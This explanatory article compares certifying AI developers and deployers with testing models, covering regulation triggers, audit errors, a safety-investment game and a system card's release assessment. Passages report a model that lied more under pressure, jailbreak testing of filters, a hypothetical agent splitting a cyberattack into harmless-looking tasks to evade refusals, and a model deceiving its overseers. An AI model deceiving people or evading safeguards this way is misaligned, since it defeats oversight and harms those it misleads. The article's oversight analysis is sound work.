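# Certifying the deployer versus certifying the model in frontier AI oversight

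## What is the difference between certifying a model and certifying the organization that runs it?

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organization meets a stated standard. In AI, it can cover a trained model or the company that trains or deploys it. To assess a model, examiners give it tasks, with its safeguards on or off, and record what it can do and what it tends to do. To assess an organization, they read policies, interview staff, sample records and test controls, all of which they can do without prompting the model. Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

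Official statements often blur the two kinds of certification. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on December 3, 2026 the White House announced an agreement by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The first pledge sounds like it concerns testing a model, and the second sounds like it concerns company procedure. A firm that is good at one may be of little use at the other, so it matters which job the auditor is given.

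### Four things to inspect, three roles

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a large AI model. For four months, only Larkfield's own staff use it, to write code and run experiments, with wide access to the company's servers and few filters. Larkfield then adds filters that block dangerous requests and sells access to outside customers. One customer, Eastmoor Bank, builds a loan assistant on the model. The assistant reads an application, looks up the applicant's records and drafts a recommendation, which a loan officer accepts or rejects.

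An examiner could start with the model, which is the trained network and is identical wherever it runs. The examiner could test whether it can write working malware, or whether it rates two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their surnames. The model always runs inside a system of instructions, filters, connected tools and data, and permissions. The same model can run in many systems, and Larkfield's runs in at least three: the coding agent inside the company, the filtered service on sale, and the bank's assistant.

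The particular use is distinct from the software. Eastmoor's loan officers might read every file closely in the first month but accept every draft unread by the sixth. A machine would then in effect be refusing loans, even though nobody had changed a line of software. An examiner assessing the two organizations would ask who at Larkfield can stop a release, whether Eastmoor logs complaints, and whether anybody reads the log.

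ISO's basic vocabulary for certification and similar checks (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) allows them to cover products, processes, systems, data, designs, claims, persons and organizations, alone or in combination. Problems arise when someone checks one object and draws a conclusion about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an assessor examines a part in isolation and treats the result as if it settled the risk of the whole. For instance, a clean malware test on Larkfield's filtered service is no evidence about the unfiltered agent that its engineers ran for four months. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer. Likewise, a spotless review of Larkfield's procedures does not measure how the model behaves.

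In this example, Larkfield has two roles and Eastmoor has one. A developer trains a model or substantially changes it. A deployer puts an AI system to use under its own authority. Larkfield is both during the four months of internal use, called internal deployment, when the model has no customers who might raise concerns. Once the bank's assistant goes live, Eastmoor is its downstream deployer, while Larkfield remains the developer and continues to deploy the model internally. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name.

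A deployer can become a developer. Brundage and colleagues count companies as developers if they significantly extend a model's capabilities, whether by further training or by adding major features such as tool use. A bank that gives the model read access to its customer files probably remains a deployer. If it retrains the model on twenty years of lending decisions, its status is less clear, and it may then need tests that it had assumed were Larkfield's responsibility.

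The roles also depend on each other for evidence. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model or system the company relies on. Eastmoor can show that its officers review every refusal, but it cannot show what went into the model's training. Larkfield's auditors will never see Eastmoor's loan officers at work, which is why Brundage and colleagues want deployment-level assessments alongside audits of developers.

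### Who checks whom

ISO classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check comes from the organization itself or from a consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing, typically a buyer. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO defines an audit as gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far the thing being audited meets requirements set beforehand.

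| Check | Who carries it out | In the example | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organization, or a consultant under its control | Larkfield tests its own model before release | An internal report, sometimes a public declaration |
| Customer audit | The buyer, or someone acting for the buyer | Eastmoor questions Larkfield's security staff before signing | A decision to buy, or a list of demands |
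| Third-party audit | An independent body | An outside laboratory tests the model, or an audit firm reviews the company | Findings against stated requirements |
| Certification | An independent certifier | A certifier audits Larkfield against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems | A certificate with a scope statement |
| Attestation | An independent accountant | An accountant examines what Larkfield's managers claim about their security controls | A report with an opinion, such as a SOC 2 report |
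| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The body examines Larkfield's certifier and never visits Larkfield to certify it | Recognition that the certifier is competent |
| Government license | The state | A regulator permits, or refuses to permit, an activity | A permission that the state can revoke |

ISO defines attestation as issuing any statement that an object meets requirements, so certification is one form of it. Accountants use the word more narrowly. In a SOC 2 report, as the Journal of Accountancy describes it, management makes an assertion about its system and controls, and a certified public accountant gives an opinion on the same points. When a software company advertises its SOC 2 report, the report is an attestation in this narrower sense. Companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", though the report is an opinion and not a certificate.

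The term "assessment" is even less precise. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group in Washington, uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify models or systems. Brundage and colleagues try to define their terms more strictly. They use "verify" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into a training run, and "evaluate" to mean measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or the organization behind it. Either could satisfy a law that calls for an "assessment" without specifying further.

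Accreditation is a check on the certifiers themselves. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* describes how an accreditation body evaluates certification bodies, which then audit and certify organizations. For AI, ISO (2025) has added ISO/IEC 42006, a set of extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. But accreditation is voluntary in most countries, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes, so a buyer who sees a certificate should also ask who, if anyone, accredited the certifier. A license differs from everything else in the table because the activity is unlawful without it. Several American proposals would have the government license private "independent verification organizations", which would assess frontier developers.

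### What a certifier vouches for, and for how long

Suppose Larkfield obtains a certificate for its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews it uses to set aims and check that it meets them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), the standard for bodies that certify management systems of every kind, the certificate is meant to demonstrate that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organization's stated policy and objectives, and that the organization has implemented it effectively. Larkfield writes that policy and those objectives itself. None of these three points covers what the model will do when a stranger asks it for help with a cyberattack.

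IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, describes a two-stage certification audit. The auditors first review the client's documents and readiness. They then go on site to check whether the system works in practice, using interviews, observation and records. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the recertification audit, and the first within twelve months of the certification decision. The auditors agree the dates with the client in advance. If Larkfield stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

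What a certificate covers depends on the scope statement, which names the sites, units and activities under examination. The certifier sets the audit's scope after discussion with the client. If Larkfield's certificate covers the customer service but not the research division, it does not cover the four months of internal use, however good the audit. According to the slides, a management-system audit is also not an audit of legal compliance. Under ISO's rulebook, auditors work by sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity.

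A model test covers one version in one configuration, so it has no equivalent of the certificate's three-year life. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when those no longer hold. Larkfield might release five models under a single certificate. This makes some sense, because governance and safety culture change more slowly than software, and Brundage and colleagues would examine governance and culture only periodically. But the date on an organizational certificate is a poor guide to how recently anyone tested the model that customers are using.

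### Who pays when the certificate is wrong

ISO's rulebook makes the certified client responsible for conforming to the standard, and the certifier responsible for gathering enough evidence to support its decision. According to ISO's vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not in itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. The rulebook also states that the client pays the certifier and that this threatens impartiality.

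Courts decide how much, if anything, a certifier owes the people a product eventually reaches, and one long case from medicine shows how unsettled the answer can be. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial-grade silicone, which is cheaper and more dangerous than the medical kind, as Hielard and Taix (2018) recount. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had certified that the implants conformed to safety rules, so patients had every reason to think that someone had checked the product. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV Rheinland's position was that its task had only ever been to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

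In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to pay 53 million euros to distributors and patients, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2015. The Toulon court found against the certifier again in January 2017 and set a provisional payment of 3,000 euros a person, in a case where two of the lawyers alone represented some 20,000 women (Medical Xpress, 2017). The next month the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies, the private firms that EU states designate to assess medical devices before sale, may be liable to the devices' end users (Simmons & Simmons, *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, 2017). It left the conditions for liability to national courts, which apply different rules (Taylor Wessing, *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*). In October 2018 France's highest court ordered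 a retrial of the case decided on appeal in 2015. German courts, by contrast, have dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to the certifier's own statement (TÜV Rheinland, *PIP breast implants*, 2023).

The European ruling interpreted a directive on medical devices. If Eastmoor's assistant wrongly turned down an applicant, the applicant would have no such directive to invoke against the firm that certified Larkfield's management system, and would probably do better to pursue the bank.

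### Existence, operation, effectiveness

Even an examiner who has picked the right object can check it at different depths. NIST, the American standards agency, defines assessing a control as determining how far the organization has implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome.

Eastmoor, for example, requires a loan officer to review every refusal. An auditor can confirm that this control exists by reading the policy and looking at the approval screen. To confirm that it operates, the auditor needs a year of logs showing that officers opened each file before deciding. Neither step tests whether the review catches mistakes, so someone also has to put faulty recommendations into the queue and count how many the officers overturn. If they overturn 11 out of 200, the control is close to worthless even though it exists and operates.

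SOC 2 reports come in two types that roughly follow the first part of this ladder. Secure Controls Framework's *What is the difference between SOC 2 Type I and Type II?* explains that a Type I report covers the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type II report covers both design and "operating effectiveness" over a period, typically six to twelve months. That phrase can mislead an outsider, because it concerns whether controls worked against the report's criteria, which may have little to do with the harm that worries the reader. NIST's definition has a similar limit, since it measures the desired outcome against the system's security or privacy requirements. If Eastmoor requires only that an officer review each refusal within a day, officers can meet that requirement every time and still refuse the wrong people.

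Assessing whether an organization's processes are effective requires assessing its models. Larkfield's release review works only if it stops dangerous models, and someone must test models to find out whether it does. CDT considers it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system after release. An auditor who wants to avoid these difficulties can check only that a process exists and operates, and the certificate may look much the same to a bank that reads only its first page.

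### Which check would have revealed it in time?

For each way AI can cause harm, asking which check would have revealed it in time is more useful than asking whether models or organizations should be certified.

If the loan assistant marks down applicants with foreign surnames, a test of Larkfield's model might reveal the bias, but only if the test covered loans. A test of the finished assistant on Eastmoor's own applications is more likely to reveal it. An organizational audit of the bank would at most show that nobody had run such a test. If Larkfield's internal agent copies passwords in its second month of use, a test before public release comes two months too late, and Eastmoor's due diligence comes even later. Only a check on Larkfield as deployer that covered internal use could have helped.

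Larkfield might also loosen a filter, causing the bank's assistant to reveal other customers' data. This is configuration drift, a change in prompts, tools, filters or permissions after the assessment. The earlier test results were accurate for the old configuration, and the next surveillance audit may be eleven months away. Automated monitoring might catch the leak the same day, and an organizational audit could at least have checked beforehand whether anyone was watching the alerts.

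Timing is also the weak point of the White House pledges. They are voluntary, and although the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

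## Why do some argue for overseeing the company rather than the model?

Any law that requires outside checks on AI must specify what it covers. It can cover models with some technical property, such as the amount of computation used to train them; uses, such as lending or hiring, whatever software is involved; or companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for covering companies, which they call entity-based regulation.

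They would oversee large developers, of which they count five to ten in the United States, both as developers and as the first deployers of their own models. In the running example, their proposal covers Larkfield but not Eastmoor Bank. They allow for some rules about models and uses, and they exclude narrow systems, such as software that only processes insurance claims.

### Triggers and requirements

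A rule has a trigger, which determines who it applies to, and requirements, which set out what they must do. Each can concern either the model or the company, so there are four combinations.

| | The rule requires something of the model | The rule requires something of the company |
|---|---|---|
| **A property of the model triggers the rule** | Any model above a computing threshold must undergo malware tests before release | Any developer that has trained one such model must screen its staff for spies |
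| **A property of the company triggers the rule** | Any developer that spends enough on research must test all its models | Any such developer must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to submit plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to basing the trigger on the model. In their illustrative alternative, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. "Covered" research means work on training broadly capable models that are meant, or can be expected, to rival ordinary human thinking. Lawmakers could change the sum, or count only spending on computing power.

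Ball and Ramakrishnan are less definite about the requirements. These could be as light as having a developer disclose its riskiest activities, including internal deployment, or as heavy as a regime like the one for nuclear plants, with operating licenses and constant inspection. Independent safety auditors for high-stakes decisions fall in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse none of these in particular and say they might disagree with each other about them. A rule triggered by a model can also impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this mixture a sensible intermediate step, and American statutes have since adopted it.

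### Why not simply count computation?

Training computation is an attractive trigger for oversight because developers can estimate it before training starts and inspectors can verify it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out. Capabilities also tend to rise with it. But the paper adds that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation.

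In September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The model did better when it had more computing power while answering, which a threshold for training computation doesn't measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because unremarkable ones cross it as computation gets cheaper. Regulators with few technical staff must then spend time on them.

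Even counting the computation used to train a model is hard. Suppose Larkfield has one model write practice problems for the next. Does the computation behind those problems count? Does a training run that crashed halfway and restarted count twice? If Larkfield uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then trains a successor on that design with far less computation, does the law cover the successor? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they worry that different states would give different answers and that developers would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

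Lawmakers could base the trigger on ability instead. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models likely to match, on common benchmarks, what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024. But benchmarks also become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models' scores bunch near the top and no longer tell them apart. A trigger based on a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, would have a worse defect in that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, it would reward developers for not looking for the trait.

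Spending is a proxy too. Somebody would have to decide whether a chip that trains models at night and serves customers by day counts as research spending, and a frugal company with an excellent algorithm might never spend a billion dollars. The argument for using spending is that it is stable. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than their models, and think legislators without technical training can follow the change. A developer might try to stay under the limit by spreading its research over several subsidiaries. Banking, bankruptcy and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few companies involved, a sham would be easy to spot.

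### When is a model new?

A rule that applies to each new model has to define "new". Suppose a developer retrains its model a little, gives it a web browser and adds a second model to check its answers. If each change counts as a new model, the developer will be filing disclosures every week. If only a fresh training run counts, it could add dangerous abilities for a year without disclosing them.

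Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by having the company report at regular intervals. In each report, the company would state whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whatever it called that decision. Similarly, a developer required to publish a specification of how its models should behave could write one document for all of them or several, as long as an up-to-date document covered each public model.

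This removes the need to define a new model, but much depends on what counts as "major", which the company decides first. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, support broad duties of this kind while risks remain poorly understood, because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely. Without that oversight, Larkfield would mostly report only what it wanted to.

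### Dangers that are not in the model

Even a perfect test of every model would miss some failures, because a company can fail while its model behaves exactly as it did when tested. For example, a foreign state could steal a valuable algorithm from Larkfield and train its own powerful model. A hostile employee could sabotage the software that monitors the internal coding agent. Managers could quietly abolish the committee that has the power to stop a release.

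Other dangers depend on more than any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous unpublished biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but an employee with access to both could combine them. They also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets. The risk depends partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software, and a check required before public release would never take place because the developer does not release the model.

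Supporters of this approach compare AI with drugs and banking. American regulators mostly approve drugs one product at a time, which works because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through anything its maker does later. Much of bank regulation applies to the institution, since a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A model that runs on its developer's servers is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change its filters at any time.

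### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view by considering what an auditor could get wrong. The two papers are not independent, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among Brundage's many co-authors. Brundage's group is most concerned about abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges the whole by a part, and describes four kinds.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. Larkfield's public chatbot might pass every test while a government customer runs a version with fewer guardrails in its own data center and Larkfield's engineers use another with wide permissions. The finding about the chatbot would be true, and would mislead only readers who took it as a description of Larkfield as a whole.

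Changes to a system's configuration can invalidate an audit result even when the model stays the same, for instance if Larkfield starts sending overnight traffic through a cheaper safety filter after the audit. The auditor may also have tested a staging copy that never matched the live service, in which case the result already didn't apply to that service when it was published.

Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. Larkfield's model might refuse to write a cyberattack, but an agent program could split the attack into twelve ordinary coding tasks, send them to the model separately and combine the results. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may do little harm inside a system with tight controls. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore be too lenient or too harsh on the company.

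The fourth error is a mismatch between strong product security and weak internal security. Larkfield's paid service might have careful logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while the file containing the trained model sits on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the file can run the model without the service's filters. Thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, and Brundage and colleagues think there are probably more cases that are not public.

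Their remedy is to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware is the least obvious of the three. If Larkfield cannot say how a tenth of its computing power is used, it may not understand its own activities, or it may be hiding a large training run from its auditors.

These errors are good reasons not to stop at a model test, but an auditor who read only Larkfield's policies and minutes would make the same kind of mistake. Auditing everything also takes a lot of work. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels as a baseline, and even that typically takes a few weeks of work on one system.

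### Smaller firms and open weights

A threshold of $1 billion leaves out everyone who spends less. This matters because dangerous abilities spread quickly beyond the largest companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, one whose trained network anybody can download, only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If Larkfield's model becomes able to break into corporate networks in March, by October anyone may be able to download a free model that can do the same.

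Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They think overseeing the largest developers would still be necessary, since new dangers are likely to show up there first, but it might not be enough. They admit they have no "very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

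Other firms also modify the models that large developers train. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research on these firms. They can remove a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities, and may do so by accident, since further training on harmless data can weaken safeguards. They can also make the model more capable. In one study the paper cites, most techniques for improving a finished model raised its scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Retraining of this kind typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

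Downstream developers, which modify other companies' models, are too numerous for the close supervision that might suit ten companies. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Verified cases of harm from such modifications were scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on the original developer will be necessary to limit what others can do to its model. They expect downstream developers to need direct duties only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

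Open weights also weaken the comparison with banks. Once Larkfield publishes its model for download, its incident team cannot recall the copies, and the copies do not include its filters. Good governance at Larkfield matters until release, but after that the model's properties matter much more. For open-weight developers, a thorough test of the model before release is therefore more useful than repeated audits of the company afterward.

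### Regulating uses instead

Another camp would regulate how people use AI rather than the models or their developers. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan should be responsible for the refusal, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a large AI model drafted it. The bank, unlike the model's developer, knows its applicants and the lending rules. This approach would also let developers experiment without waiting for a license.

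Ball and Ramakrishnan base part of their case on HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans from developers, distributors and business users for any AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to things like jobs, banking or health care. The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect that access, including small steps before the final choice. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Supporters of use-based rules can reply that this is a fault in one definition, although Ball and Ramakrishnan count at least a dozen states with bills that follow the same pattern. A narrower rule that covered only final decisions on loans or job applications would avoid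 most of this criticism.

Their other argument would hold even if the rules were better drafted. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, the problem exists before any customer uses the model. Eastmoor's staff could follow every procedure and still miss it, because they have neither the training records nor the means to examine the network, and the model might be deceiving them too. So neither a rule about lending nor an audit of the bank is likely to reveal the problem. An audit of Larkfield might, but only if it included testing the model and reviewing how Larkfield trained it, since the company's policies could be in order even if the model were deceptive.

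The best place to regulate probably depends on the harm. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to work out which parts of the past decade's AI policy still apply to general-purpose models and where those models need new rules. The older approach of overseeing the lender still makes sense for biased lending, but much less for a stolen algorithm, because no use-based rule would cover it until somebody used it.

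### How a weak rule downstream can lower safety

Another possible drawback of putting the duties on the downstream firm is that the developer may respond by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use game theory to analyze a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular market.

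The regulator starts by announcing minimum safety levels, which it enforces strictly. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety. The downstream firm sees that level and can raise it but not lower it. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. A safer product earns more revenue, which the firms share. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The main version of the game also lets the firms invest in performance.

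An earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues contains a simpler game with safety alone, which is easy to work through by hand. Call the developer's safety level *a* and the final level *b*. If the firms split revenue equally and the other constants are set to 1, then:

- developer's profit = ½*b* − *a*²
- downstream firm's profit = ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. It therefore adds 0.25, however much the developer has contributed. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

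Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 the market already delivers. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the law requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49 even if it has to do so alone. That would cost the downstream firm 0.2401 and bring in 0.245 in revenue, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 and pays nothing, which beats the 0.1875 it earned before. It stops investing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

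The drop is small here because the floor is so close to 0.5. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a floor just above 0.375 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the developer does better by carrying on as before. Above 0.5 the rule does raise safety, though at first the downstream firm does nearly all the work. Rules on the developer have quite different effects, as the same formulas show:

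| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer floor of 0.5, downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without any rule. They could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer has put in 0.5, the downstream firm earns 0.313 by adding 0.25 and only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised, so it would break its promise. The developer can foresee this and would not put in 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device in such cases, because it lets each firm invest knowing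 that the other must do so too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with costs of this form, if both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak downstream rule will backfire. In their simulations, the effect persists when the firms can bargain over how to share the revenue. It never occurs when the regulator targets the developer alone.

It is less clear how far this applies to real companies. The game assumes that customers pay for safety. A bank may well pay for a loan assistant that makes few mistakes, but customers may not pay to prevent a cyberattack on strangers. If the market would have produced no safety at all, a weak rule cannot reduce it. The game also assumes that downstream firms can only add safety, whereas the research that Williams and colleagues review shows that they can remove it. And it includes only one developer,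 which cannot lose customers to a rival by getting a reputation for carelessness. In Fast Company Middle East's article about the research, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should prefer audits, taxes or liability.

The floor in the game is also a minimum safety level for the finished product. A certificate that Eastmoor has an AI policy and keeps good records sets no such minimum, so the result does not directly apply to organizational certification. The result concerns which company bears the duty, not whether an examiner should look at that company's models or its procedures.

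Still, if the law makes only Eastmoor check its loan assistant for bias, Larkfield has less reason to look for bias before selling the model. The problem may be worse than the game suggests, because in the worked example both firms pay the same price for the same amount of safety. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a downstream company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. Eastmoor would probably have to spend more than Larkfield to find the same flaw, and might miss it altogether.

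## What can an assessment of the model establish?

Eastmoor has to take the model largely on trust, whereas Larkfield can test it directly and invite others to do so. A real assessment best shows what such tests can settle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers the company's tests of a new model before release. A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, tendencies and safeguards. This one covers a single trained network in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser blocks and is available only to vetted customers. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

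Most of the tests check what Anthropic made as a developer. A few draw on its staff's use of the model, so they concern Anthropic as a deployer.

### From a threat to a release decision

An assessor has to start from a specific threat, because "is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, distinguishes two threats from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon.

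Next come the tasks. Nobody can test a model by having volunteers build a weapon, so assessors choose exercises that need some of the same skills. Anthropic's automated tests for the two threats produced these results:

| Task | Score that Anthropic treats as notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning exercises about obtaining a dangerous virus | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
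| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of companies that make it to order | All five criteria for all 10 viruses | All five criteria for 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their measured scores | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people, with a higher mark for beating the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |
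| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

Specialists in chemical and biological defense also worked with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

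The assessor must also draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If a model refuses to answer questions about viruses, its score of zero doesn't show how well it could answer them. For the expert sessions, Anthropic therefore mostly used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards against harmful requests, and gave it web search and research tools.

Tendencies need different tests from capabilities, since a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do it. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and less than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, lying more often when instructed to and when the harm seemed low. People inside and outside the company also tested Fable's filters by trying to get past them. Anthropic reports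 no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is an especially damaging way around the filters.

The assessor then compares all this with the threshold, but the scores alone are not decisive. Mythos 5.1 beat at least the lower benchmark on every task in the table except DNA screening. Anthropic decided that the model might have reached CB-1 and treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, although it had done well on both automated tests meant for that threat. Anthropic considers those tests necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to experts' complaints that the model seldom offered new ideas, went along with weak plans and sometimes misreported what earlier research had found.

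One exercise suggested the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease, and the other three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the CB-2 threshold concerns replacing scarce experts, and another assessor with the same evidence might have been less confident that the model fell short.

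Finally, the developer decides what to release and to whom. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable and kept Mythos for vetted users. Other developers work in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, capability assessment, elicitation and outside testing, and ends with a conclusion. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post since updated, says it starts adding protections before a model reaches the company's thresholds, called critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added another set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some areas of risk.

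For some threats, tests of the model no longer help much. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The company has stopped running its automated tests for this because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, based on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research, which did not show AI causing a sustained doubling. In November it said in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. To check either statement, an outsider would have to examine the company.

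### Models that recognize a test

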